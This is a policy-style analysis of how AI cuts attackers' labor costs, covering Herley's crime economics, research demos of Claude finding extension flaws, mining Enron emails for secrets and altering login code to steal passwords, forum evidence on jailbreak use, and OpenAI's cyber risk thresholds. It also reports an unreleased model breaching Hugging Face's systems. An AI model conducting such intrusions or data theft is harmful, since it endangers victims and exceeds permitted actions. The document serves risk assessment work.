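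In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Google threat analyst Rohit Nambiar attributes the October campaign to unsophisticated users of other people's tools and says there is no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. AI could still save a lot of labor with a human involved, since one person can direct many agents. If the users were unsophisticated, ARTEX may also have given the group capability uplift. However, CrowdStrike has traced the same group's espionage back to 2021, before it saw the group use any AI tools of this kind. The relevant baseline for an established group is the number of staff hours it previously spent per intrusion, which investigators can't determine from the traces on a victim's network.

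## Do attacks increase when attacker labor gets cheaper?

Cheaper labor should lead to more attacks when labor makes up most of an attack's cost and attackers can easily get whatever else they need. Discussions on criminal forums up to July 2026 suggest that AI has helped people run bot accounts, send bulk messages and commit some kinds of fraud on a larger scale, but has changed hacking little. Counts of attacks are harder to interpret, because many things besides AI can raise them.

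### Why a lower cost brings in poorer targets

An attacker who wants money will attack only if the expected takings exceed the cost. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes this condition as:

*E*{*G*} − *C* > 0

Here *E*{*G*} is the average gain per attempt, counting failures as well as successes, and *C* is the cost, which includes finding a victim and turning access into money. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that cost is the main thing that limits cybercrime, even though it often looks negligible. If attempts cost nothing, criminals would attack everyone continuously, and spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

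When an attempt costs less, more people become worth attacking. The increase depends on how many people were just below the old cutoff. Suppose the number of people from whom an attacker can expect to take more than *v* dollars is proportional to 1/*v*^1.5. Wealth is distributed roughly this way, with a few very rich people and many poorer ones, but the exponent is only an illustration. If the cost per attempt falls to a tenth, about 32 times as many people are worth attacking, because 10^1.5 is about 32. The total that attackers can expect to take rises only about 3.2 times, because the added targets have less to lose. The number of attacks can therefore grow much faster than the damage. Both figures assume that attackers reach everyone worth attacking, which real attackers can't do.

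A lower cost also lets attackers choose their targets less carefully. Nobody can tell from the outside who will fall for a fraud, so attackers have to rely on signs such as an address or an occupation. Herley shows that, to break even, they need signs for which:

frequency among people who would pay ÷ frequency among everyone else ≥ *T*/*d*

*T* is the success rate at which the attacker breaks even, and *d* is the share of the population who would pay. For the imaginary fraud crew from earlier, *T* falls from 1 in 455 to 1 in 4,545 once automation makes each attempt cheaper. If one person in 10,000 would pay, the crew at first needs signs that are 22 times as common among those people as among everyone else, but after automation it needs signs only 2.2 times as common. Herley gives mammograms a ratio of about 14.5 on the same measure, so the crew at first needs a more discriminating test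 than a mammogram and later can use a much cruder one.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that need work on each target

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets less than doubles the cost. Once a criminal has the infrastructure, for example, sending ten million phishing emails costs barely more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's talk. In a non-scalable attack, somebody has to work on each target, so twice as many targets cost twice as much. Non-scalable attacks include spear phishing and scams that start with a mass mailing and continue with a long personal correspondence.

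Herley illustrates the difference with a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. At the US minimum wage, the same money would pay for an attacker to spend an hour on each of 386 people. The last row of the table applies the same calculation to the AI phishing tool that Heiding and colleagues tested, which cost about four cents per email in model fees.

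| Method | Targets reached for $2,800 | Takings needed per target, compared with spam |
|---|---|---|
| Generic spam | 350 million | Same |
| One hour of human work per target | 386 | About 900,000 times as much |
| AI-written personal email at four cents | 70,000 | 5,000 times as much |

Personal attention makes up part of the difference by fooling more people. Herley cites an experiment in which 72 percent of targeted phishing emails succeeded, compared with 16 percent of generic ones, a 4.5-fold improvement. Even with that improvement, the attacker who works by hand would need victims worth about 200,000 times as much as the average spam victim, while the attacker with the AI tool would need victims worth about 1,100 times as much, who are far more common. The 1,100 figure leaves out any human time spent running the tool, so the real figure would be somewhat higher.

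*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that most people never experience most attacks because they aren't worth anyone's individual effort. AI weakens this protection for people who are worth more than a few cents to an attacker but less than an hour's wages. It helps attackers much less when each target is worth almost nothing. Herley calculated that personalizing the spam campaign would have paid only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email. Four cents is 2,000 times that amount, so this kind of spam would remain generic.

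Some research on potential victims that used to cost too much may now be profitable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally help an attacker get into a bank account. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would have cost far more than the information was worth. In the 2026 phishing experiment by Czybik and colleagues, a personalized message cost three cents. If research cost the same per person, researching a million people would cost $30,000. An attacker who could take $1,000 from each account would need to get into more than 30 of them to make a profit. But many people never publish their dog's name, and an attacker who gets into an account may still be unable to take money from it.

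### Little-used software and tailored extortion

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply this reasoning to language models. They argue that attackers have had to choose between breadth, hitting millions of people in the same way, and depth, spending great effort on one valuable target. Language models could let them do both. They describe the value of an attack as:

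value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a vulnerability and developing the attack

The last term explains why criminals have concentrated on popular software. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break into than one with 10 million, but it isn't 1,000 times easier, so the popular program offers a better return. If a model makes the search cheap enough, programs with few users become worth attacking, and many of them still have flaws because nobody has looked for them.

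To test this, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged possible vulnerabilities in 54. People checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them high-severity. The model fees came to $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw.

Suppose an attacker could make 25 cents from each user of a vulnerable extension. At $90 per flaw, any extension with more than 360 users would be worth attacking. But the $90 doesn't include checking the reports. If each of the 54 reports took half an hour to check, at $60 an hour, checking would add $1,620 and raise the cost per serious flaw to $630. The attacker would then need 2,520 users, more than any of the extensions had. The wage, the checking time and the 25 cents are all assumptions, but Carlini and colleagues also judged that this attack was very unlikely to be profitable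 in 2025. They expected the cost of false reports to fall to almost nothing once models could test their own findings. The agents that broke into AISI's simulated networks in 2026 had to test for themselves which weaknesses worked, so models may already be able to do this for some kinds of software.

Carlini and his co-authors also looked at extortion. Ransomware gangs usually make the same threat to everyone, because finding out what each victim would pay to protect takes a person's time. They used the published emails of 150 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, in place of stolen data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the emails and correctly inferred that one employee was having an affair with a coworker. Processing the full collection would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per mailbox, which is a lot to spend on a victim who may have no secrets.

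Model prices can fall quickly, though. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price and was better at finding passwords in the same emails. A similar fall would cut the cost of searching a mailbox for secrets from $20 to about 20 cents.

In another test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet altered the login code on five kinds of web server so that it would copy users' passwords to the attacker. The model made the change on all five but failed to restart one. Carlini and colleagues note that any moderately skilled programmer with access to a server could do the same. But doing it by hand on thousands of servers running different software would take far too long, so the model's main contribution is scale.

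They also argue that a model's mistakes matter little to this kind of attacker. If 10 percent of attempts fail because the model reported a vulnerability that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10 percent of the value. That is right when a failed attempt has almost no consequences for the attacker, but some failures alert a defender, as when a clumsy message from a hacked account prompts a friend to warn its owner. The experiments are good evidence that one attacker can now give many targets individual attention. They were demonstrations by researchers, so they don't show that criminals have begun to do it.

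### When something other than labor is scarce

Cheaper labor has little effect on the number of attacks if labor wasn't what limited it. In the original example, the crew spent $10 per attempt on labor and $1 on everything else. The table keeps the crew's budget at $100,000 a month and the fall in labor cost from $10 to $0.10 per attempt, but varies the other costs.

| Other costs per attempt | Attempts before | Attempts after | Increase |
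|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9,091 | 90,909 | 10 times |
| $10 | 5,000 | 9,901 | 2 times |
| $100 | 909 | 999 | 1.1 times |

With $10 of other costs, the crew saves 99 percent of its labor but doesn't quite double its attempts. A study that measured labor alone would overestimate the added danger.

Other limits are absolute, at least for a while. If the crew already has about 45 victims a month and can launder money from only 60, it can increase its successful attempts by only about a third, however cheap labor becomes. Herley describes such a limit in the theft of bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves use "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule is good for only one or two transfers. The supply of mules limited the business, and stolen passwords sold for a tiny fraction of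 the money in the accounts. Using AI to steal more passwords would have added to a stock that thieves already couldn't use.

This limit is weaker for frauds in which victims send cryptocurrency themselves. Carlini and colleagues say Bitcoin changed the economics of malware by making illicit payments easier. Scam compounds still employ people to launder what they take, but they don't depend on a bank transfer going unnoticed.

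Attackers also need accounts to send messages from, and platforms close accounts that behave like bots. They need the attention of people who may already get more scam messages than they can read. And they compete with each other. If every crew sends ten times as many messages to the same people, they can't all find ten times as many victims. Herley compares this to industrial mass production, where greater supply lowers the price. As more criminals automate the same attack, each stolen password or hijacked computer brings in less money. Some attackers may respond by launching even more attacks, so attempts can keep rising after profits stop growing.

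The objection is strong, but the current bottleneck may not last. A crew that saves $10 per attempt can offer more for accounts or mules, and higher prices may attract more suppliers. Some of the scarce inputs are also other kinds of labor. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, identify the dull work of administration, customer management and cashing out as a key barrier to growth in many criminal businesses. If AI takes over only the writing, such a business will grow only until its administrators are fully occupied, but it can grow further if AI takes over their work too.

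### What people on criminal forums report

Hughes and his co-authors, all cybercrime researchers, looked for such changes in more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, and closely read about 3,200 of them. They later extended the data to July 10, 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575.

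They compared their findings with two imagined futures. In the more extreme one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents package a whole criminal business so that one person can run it. People still do some of the work, and the operators soon compete for infected computers, servers and customers. In the milder one, "Vibercrime", criminals adopt AI assistants piecemeal. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Skilled people get somewhat more done, novices may produce a lot of poor software, and the business stays much the same.

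Hughes and colleagues found elements of both, on a modest scale. AI had caused little disruption in hacking. Skilled users saved some time on ordinary programming, but novices got little from AI and usually did better with ready-made scripts. Much of the technical work was already automated or done with tools others had written, so AI had little labor left to replace. The researchers found almost no discussion of AI agents running botnets (networks of hijacked computers), setting up servers or cashing out.

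AI adoption had gone furthest in work that was already automated and earned little per message or page, such as social media bots, search-engine spam and some romance scams. The search-engine spammers show that AI can raise volume without making criminals richer. Their websites earn advertising money from visitors, and this income fell as people turned to chatbots and Google's AI search summaries, so the spammers used AI to produce more pages. Cheaper writing made the increase possible, but falling revenue per page was a large part of the reason.

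Some users reported the opposite response in romance scams. They said victims had become more suspicious of automated messages, and some victims were talking to commercial chatbots instead. Other users advised sellers of sexual content to advertise conversations with a real woman and charge more for them. Where victims value human attention because AI messages are so common, cheap AI labor could lead to fewer, more expensive interactions.

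In the first half of 2026, many people on the forums started using Claude for programming. Using it seems to have become expected rather than a source of extra profit, and many users complained that they couldn't make money from the software they built. They also talked more about phone farms, which are collections of real phones that make bots look like separate people. This fits the bottleneck argument, because once AI can write the posts, the operator needs more devices and accounts that platforms will accept.

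Developers' safeguards also slowed adoption. After late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, often stopped working within days. Looking for new ones takes time, which offsets some of the labor saved. Users could turn to open models that nobody can update or restrict, but found them slower and less capable.

The study covers a large part of the open criminal underground but provides little evidence about states, organized crime groups or private channels. People with a profitable method also have a good reason not to post about it. The researchers reply that if AI were transforming these crimes, people would be selling tools and guides for it on the forums. That expectation was reasonable for earlier technologies but is weaker for AI, because when users asked for bots that could browse like a person, others told them to use ordinary commercial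 agents. ARTEX, the program behind the espionage campaign of October 2026, is free to download, so nobody needs to sell it. That campaign also took place three months after the forum data end.

Forum posts also show what people discuss rather than how many attacks they launch. A crew that uses an ordinary chatbot to send ten times as many messages may never mention it. The study is therefore good evidence that AI hadn't transformed the business of open cybercrime by mid-2026, but weaker evidence about the number of attacks.

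### Whether AI has raised the number of attacks

Propaganda should respond to cheaper labor more directly than fraud does, because propagandists don't have to launder stolen money. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of AI's impact from a real state-backed disinformation campaign. When a propaganda site adopts AI partway through its life, researchers can compare its work before and after, with the sponsor and aim much the same.

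Such a comparison has to cover both output and persuasiveness. If a site uses AI to publish twice as many articles, the operation can do more if each article persuades its readers as well as before, but gains nothing if each persuades half as many. It also matters whether anyone reads the extra articles. Even a careful comparison of one site can't easily separate the effect of AI from that of a larger budget that arrived at the same time.

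For crime in general, Hughes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luu and Samuel, which found that internet addresses linked to abuse and reports of cryptocurrency scams both increased after the release of ChatGPT. The timing is weak evidence that AI caused the increases, because cryptocurrency scams attract more criminals and victims when cryptocurrency prices rise, and the number of reports also depends on how many victims come forward.

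A flat count is just as hard to interpret. The FBI's count of phishing complaints stayed flat in 2023, but attackers may have sent more messages while email filters improved, and complaints don't include messages that filters stopped. The 2023 count is also very weak evidence about models that can research a target and write to them without help.

Researchers could learn more by comparing crimes that AI makes cheaper with crimes it hardly affects. If reports of text-based fraud rose by 40 percent over some period while reports of card theft at cash machines rose by 30 percent, AI might account for roughly the 10-point difference. This estimate would still be uncertain, because some card thieves might have switched to online fraud. That would widen the difference without adding any crime, so the estimate would overstate AI's effect on crime as a whole.

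The most striking figure from 2026 is the ARTEX campaign's count of more than 200 targets in 11 days, which is good evidence that a group can now attack many targets at once. To work out the increase caused by AI, one would also need to know how many organizations the same group attacked in a typical 11 days before it had ARTEX, and whether other groups attacked more or fewer targets over the same period. The campaign makes volume uplift in espionage plausible, but it can't show how large the increase is or whether intrusions worldwide have risen.

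### Which attacks are most likely to increase

Attacks are most likely to increase where AI replaces labor that makes up a large share of the cost, the attacker can buy or automate the rest, and each target is worth more than the AI costs. The table applies these conditions to the main kinds of attack. The last column is a judgment, since no measured trend isolates AI's effect on any of these attacks.

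| Attack | What AI makes cheaper | What may still limit it | Likely change in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and bot posts | Writing | Accounts and readers' attention | Large increase in posts, smaller increase in influence |
| Personalized phishing of ordinary people | Research and writing | Email filters and cashing out | Large increase in emails, smaller increase in thefts |
| Romance baiting | Weeks of conversation | Senior staff, laundering and wary victims | Increase, but slower where captive labor costs less than AI |
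| Intrusion and extortion of smaller organizations | Hours of expert work | Active defenders and collecting payment | Increase likely, size very uncertain |
| Generic spam | Very little | Tiny earnings per email | Little change |
| The most advanced state espionage | Some technical work | Rare access and the need to stay hidden | Little change |

The case that cheaper labor will increase attacks is strongest for personalized phishing, because experiments have measured both its low cost and its success. Thefts should rise more slowly than emails, since the people attackers add to their lists have less money and somebody still has to get money out of each victim who clicks.

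The forecast for smaller organizations depends more on recent tests, and it conflicts with the forum evidence that hacking had changed little. Timing may explain part of the conflict, because the agents that completed whole intrusions cheaply and reliably appeared mostly after the forum data end. Like the little-used software that Carlini and his co-authors studied, a small company or school may be poorly defended but not worth a week of an expert's time. If an agent can do the same work for a few hundred dollars, a modest ransom would cover the cost. Attackers would still have to get past any defenses and persuade the organization to pay.

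## Do AI developers' safety frameworks count replaced labor?

In a safety framework, an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it tests for and the precautions it will take when a model has them. OpenAI's framework counts replaced labor in computer hacking, but mostly leaves out labor saved in fraud and propaganda and by trained biologists. OpenAI mentions cost when it defines a new risk, but a risk must also be severe and sudden to qualify, and the harm from cheaper routine crime usually builds up gradually.

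OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its criteria and that some of its reporting parallels Anthropic's. But a few words about cost or scale can change what a framework covers, so conclusions about OpenAI's framework don't automatically apply to other developers' frameworks.

### What OpenAI means by "net new"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out three Tracked Categories, the areas in which the company tests models most closely: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An area qualifies if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

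1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a route from the AI ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could include the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and without frontier AI.
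5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI's definition of "net new" includes familiar kinds of attack if the outcome was previously impossible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The imaginary fraud crew from earlier meets this definition because a model lets it make 90,909 attempts a month for $100,000, and the same number would cost $1 million by hand.

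The crew qualifies more clearly on cost than on scale, because a richer gang could already have paid $1 million. If the cost condition is read literally, even a model that lets a crew do $100,000 of work for $99,000 meets it, because nobody could do that work for $99,000 before. OpenAI doesn't state how large the saving has to be, so the other criteria have to rule out trivial savings.

OpenAI's definition is still a broader test than the Frontier Model Forum's because it requires assessors to consider price. An assessor who follows the Forum's test could disregard a model that commits the same fraud equally well for a tenth of the price.

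### Why cheap fraud still falls outside

The crew is much further from meeting the severity criterion. Automation raises its victims' losses by about $24.5 million a year. It would take about 8,100 such crews to add $200 billion in losses in a year, which is the minimum that "hundreds of billions" can mean.

OpenAI doesn't specify whether its severe-harm threshold applies to one event or to everything people do with a model, and it gives no period over which to count the damage. Ordinary fraud could meet the threshold only if assessors add up all users' crimes, for example when thousands of gangs adopt the same model.

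The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable favors the narrower reading. Each fraud victim loses money immediately, but total losses become severe only after months, and banks, police and the developer can respond in the meantime. OpenAI has a good reason to treat such harm differently from an epidemic, which may be impossible to stop by the time anyone notices it. But people can respond to a gradual rise in fraud only if somebody is measuring it.

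OpenAI's framework does not cover propaganda. The first version, from 2023, had a category for persuasion, but the 2025 revision removed it because persuasion risks did not fit the framework's criteria. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company handles these risks through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument for removal unpersuasive. He agrees that much of the response has to come from society, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from doing its part.

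The old category would also have largely missed saved labor, because its highest threshold required content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act. A model that wrote mediocre posts for a third of the usual cost would save a propagandist a lot of money without coming near that threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal requirements, does have risk tiers for harmful manipulation, so it may cover some propaganda.

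### Which savings reach a threshold

OpenAI uses the five criteria to select areas of risk, and two thresholds in each area to rate individual models. A model is High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, so a High rating doesn't require a new route. A model is Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI classes a model as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The risk OpenAI associates with this threshold is a larger volume of existing attacks, which is very close to volume uplift.

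By contrast, a model meets the biological threshold for High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new threat without human intervention.

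The table applies these texts to seven cases. The ratings are a reading of the wording, and OpenAI's staff might decide differently.

| What the model does | Mainly new ability or saved labor? | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Runs most of a fraud crew's conversations | Saved labor | None |
| Writes propaganda posts for a third of the cost | Saved labor | None |
| Runs whole intrusions that a skilled gang already carries out by hand | Saved labor | High |
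| Speeds up one step of an intrusion that was never the bottleneck | Saved labor | None |
| Helps a novice make a known pathogen | New ability | High |
| Lets an expert make a known pathogen in a tenth of the hours | Saved labor | None |
| Makes a regulated pathogen with laboratory equipment and no people | Saved labor for an expert, new ability for others | Critical |

A model that saves an expert biologist 90 percent of their hours reaches neither of OpenAI's thresholds, because the expert isn't a novice and the pathogen isn't new. A model that saves all of those hours reaches the highest threshold. Yet OpenAI associates a High rating with more frequent biological attacks, among other dangers, and an expert who works ten times faster could contribute to that. This gap may not matter much if very few trained people want to commit such an attack. It matters more for a group that expects most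 of its attempts to fail, because it can use the saved hours to try again.

OpenAI's focus on bottlenecks fits the economics of hacking well, but it is hard to decide when a model has removed one. OpenAI doesn't give a number of hours or a cost per intrusion, and it doesn't define "reasonably hardened". Assessors could also disagree about whether a model has removed a bottleneck if it saves a great deal of labor on several steps without completing an operation.

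Two models can also both be rated High even if one saves attackers much more labor than the other. Suppose one model needs ten hours of human supervision per intrusion and its successor needs ten minutes. One operator can supervise 60 times as many intrusions with the successor, but both models are rated High unless the successor also meets the Critical definition. The 2025 revision removed the framework's lower levels, so there is no rating for a model that saves attackers a moderate amount of labor.

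OpenAI promises not to release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, points out that the sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance the company needs. So even when a model is rated High because it saves attackers labor, the framework leaves a lot of room for judgment about what OpenAI must do.

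### When a model needs no human help

One of the two routes to a Critical cyber rating also concerns labor, at least in part. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. Skilled people already find such flaws, so a model that meets this definition replaces their work and also covers many more systems. Under the other route, the model must devise and carry out a novel strategy for a whole attack, given only a general goal.

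OpenAI has since applied this threshold. In August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out a Critical rating for its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on the grounds that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

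These ratings fit the UK AI Security Institute's results on its better-protected simulated network, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run and Astra succeeded in every completed run. So OpenAI did not wait for a model to break into such a network reliably before rating it High.

OpenAI's published results for a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, show how saved labor and new discoveries can be mixed. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of these, 588 were previously unknown and 360 were already known. Specialists could have written exploits for at least some of the 360 by hand. If each took two working days, all 360 would take one person about three years.

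The two days are an assumption, because OpenAI reports the number of exploits, not hours. The word "helped" also doesn't specify how much work people did.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. The announcement followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the change as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by mid-November 2026.

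OpenAI's announced changes mainly concern what its own models might do during training and testing. The company wants to combine monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security controls. It also wants the framework to better reflect future models' abilities, which could change its thresholds. But nothing in the announcement deals with attackers' costs or working hours.

At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. In November, OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels to rate GPT-6 Cyber. The April 2025 text is therefore still the best guide to how OpenAI treats replaced labor, although the company's internal practice may have changed.

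### Attackers who gain speed but no new techniques

Reports on real attacks often conclude that AI makes attackers faster without giving them new techniques. Two examples are Anthropic's account of the espionage group GTG-1002 and CrowdStrike's account of Vapor Panda. In each campaign, AI agents did much of the work with familiar methods.

The same distinction came up in June 2026, when the intelligence agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that models capable of serious hacking were months from being widely available. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* reports that outside experts argued the models were not an entirely new threat. Its author agrees but argues that speed has changed, and with it the potential volume of attacks.

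Existing defenses remain useful if attackers use familiar techniques. The agencies recommended faster software patching and tighter login controls. The absence of new techniques also counts against a Critical rating based on novel strategy.

AI can increase harm just by speeding up work that attackers could already do. Suppose a company installs security updates 14 days after their release, and attackers used to need 20 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack. The company was safe because it installed the update before the attack was ready. If AI cuts the attackers' work to two days, the company is exposed for 12 days, even though the flaw, the technique and the company's update schedule haven't changed.

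An attacker can gain a new ability even when the techniques are old. The agencies warned that a non-expert could now use existing techniques to coordinate an intrusion that used to need a trained team. "No new capabilities" can therefore mean either that no technique is new to the world or that no attacker can do anything they couldn't do before. Investigators can establish the first from the traces of an attack, but to establish the second they need to know who the attackers are and what they could do earlier.

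A developer's threat report also covers only what the developer can observe. The developer can study accounts on its own service, but an attacker who downloads an open model leaves no record there. The developer may see one request for a script without learning how many targets the attacker used it on. If such reports describe no new techniques, that is useful evidence about the methods people ask models for, but much weaker evidence about the number of attacks.

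### The case for putting severe and new risks first

Developers have limited staff for testing, and misjudging a model's pandemic risk could kill far more people than misjudging its phishing risk. OpenAI explains its high threshold this way, saying it wants the worst risks to receive attention in proportion to their size. It leaves many smaller harms to its other safety work.

This is a good reason to test for biological weapons first, but not to treat everything below the threshold as small. Suppose a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a $200 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $200 million a year. Eight fraud crews like the imaginary one would add about $196 million a year, with near certainty. Many people would still put the disaster first, since it could kill people, overwhelm the institutions that repair damage and leave no chance to correct the mistake. But the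 fraud losses are large enough to be worth measuring separately. OpenAI could do this in its other safety work, and publishing the result would make the division of labor easier to defend.

A second argument for the current approach is that a developer can test before release whether a model completes an intrusion, but cannot observe how many intrusions criminals will later attempt. That number depends on laundering, defenses and how many people want to attack. OpenAI requires that a risk be measurable, which reflects a sensible worry about thresholds that nobody could apply.

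A developer can measure hours per completed task before release, even if it can't predict volume. OpenAI already defines one danger, AI self-improvement, by labor and time. It rates a model High in this category if the model's effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' situation in 2024. One sign of a Critical rating is that a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, and this pace lasts several months.

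Those measurements are easier because OpenAI can observe its own researchers but not criminals. To measure a gang's labor, the developer would have to substitute paid professionals for the gang's staff, which would make the test somewhat less realistic. Completion tests have the same weakness, since their participants aren't criminals either. The self-improvement thresholds show that OpenAI accepts an approximate measure of labor when it considers the danger important enough.

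The objection about legitimate users is stronger. A model that writes a fraudster's emails can also write ordinary business letters, and one that finds security flaws for attackers can also find them for system owners. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues for giving trusted people across society access to defensive tools, partly because advanced hacking abilities are unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long. Small hospitals, local banks and utilities may gain the most, since they can rarely afford a security team.

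Broad restrictions could block many more innocent users than criminals. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are criminals, and a filter catches 90 percent of the criminals and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everyone else. It would block 90 criminals and 9,999 innocent users, or about 111 innocent users for each criminal. That would be hard to justify for an ordinary skill such as letter writing, especially if the criminals could switch to an open model the same day.

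However, a developer can count saved labor in a risk assessment without deciding to block the skill. OpenAI notes that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. The safeguards it lists include access based on trust and monitoring that catches malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. It released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers, with plans to expand access. A developer that found its model saved fraudsters a lot of labor could look for accounts that manage hundreds of similar conversations, without restricting people who write a few letters. This would miss careful criminals who spread their work over many accounts, though doing so would add back some of the labor they had saved.

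### How a series of small savings disappears

A labor saving can also drop out of an assessment because developers release models often and compare each one with the last. Suppose each of seven releases cuts the labor in an attack by 30 percent. The labor that remains is:

0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08

About 8 percent of the original labor is left, so the same staff could make about 12 times as many attempts if labor were the only limit. But no release removed more than 30 percent of the labor that remained before it. If assessors investigated only models that cut attackers' labor at least in half compared with the previous model, they would investigate none of the seven. If they compared each model with the original amount of labor instead, they would investigate the second, because only 49 percent would remain.

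Other costs make each later step look even smaller. The table uses a fixed budget and the fraud crew's original costs per attempt, $10 for labor and $1 for everything else.

| Release | Labor cost per attempt | Attempts compared with the start | Increase over the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $7.00 | 1.4 times | 38% |
| Second | $4.90 | 1.9 times | 36% |
| Fourth | $2.40 | 3.2 times | 30% |
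| Seventh | $0.82 | 6.0 times | 19% |

By the seventh release, the crew makes six times as many attempts as at the start, but an assessor who looks only at the latest model sees the smallest increase so far. This example applies the Frontier Model Forum's concept of "risk creep" to labor.

OpenAI avoids most of this problem in biology by naming the tools of 2021 as the baseline for a High rating, so savings from earlier models can't become part of that baseline. The cyber threshold has no date and refers to "existing" bottlenecks. If one model removes a bottleneck, an assessor could argue that the next model has nothing left to remove. OpenAI doesn't seem to read the threshold that way, since it has rated several models High, but a date would remove the ambiguity.

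If the seven releases came from seven companies, a fixed baseline would hold the last one responsible for savings that the other six had created. If criminals could already use the sixth model, withholding the seventh would prevent only the last 19 percent increase. That limits what one company can achieve by holding back, but victims still face the whole sixfold increase once all seven models are released, which is a reason to report both figures.

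OpenAI keeps the biological baseline fixed but allows rivals' behavior to affect its safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

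The last condition prevents two companies with the same policy from taking turns to undercut each other, because neither may lower its safeguards below the other's. But the least careful developer's safeguards still determine how far both can lower theirs. If OpenAI judged overall risk by comparing each relaxation only with the situation just before it, a series of small increases in risk could also pass one at a time, just as the seven labor savings did.

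## How could a risk assessment measure replaced labor?

Assessors already have methods for estimating some of what they need to know. Google DeepMind has estimated how many days of skilled work the stages of past attacks required. SaferAI, a research organization, has estimated how many attacks AI might add. Researchers at Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere have modeled how much time attackers are willing to spend. None of these projects timed people carrying out the same attack with and without a model. A trial with professionals could do this, and it would probably need fewer participants than a trial of whether novices succeed.

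### Pricing each stage of an attack

Statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of ordinary purchases. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest doing the same for attackers with a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks whose costs assessors would estimate again as models improve. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the attacks. The team analyzed more than 12,000 recorded cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's data on past incidents. It settled on seven types: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a website with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting messages between two parties), SQL injection (slipping commands into a website's database), zero-day attacks and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page).
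2. Find the stages that cost attackers the most.
3. Test models on those stages. The proposed measures are how long the model takes compared with a person without AI, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets.
4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score", which rises with the amount a model could cut from attackers' costs.

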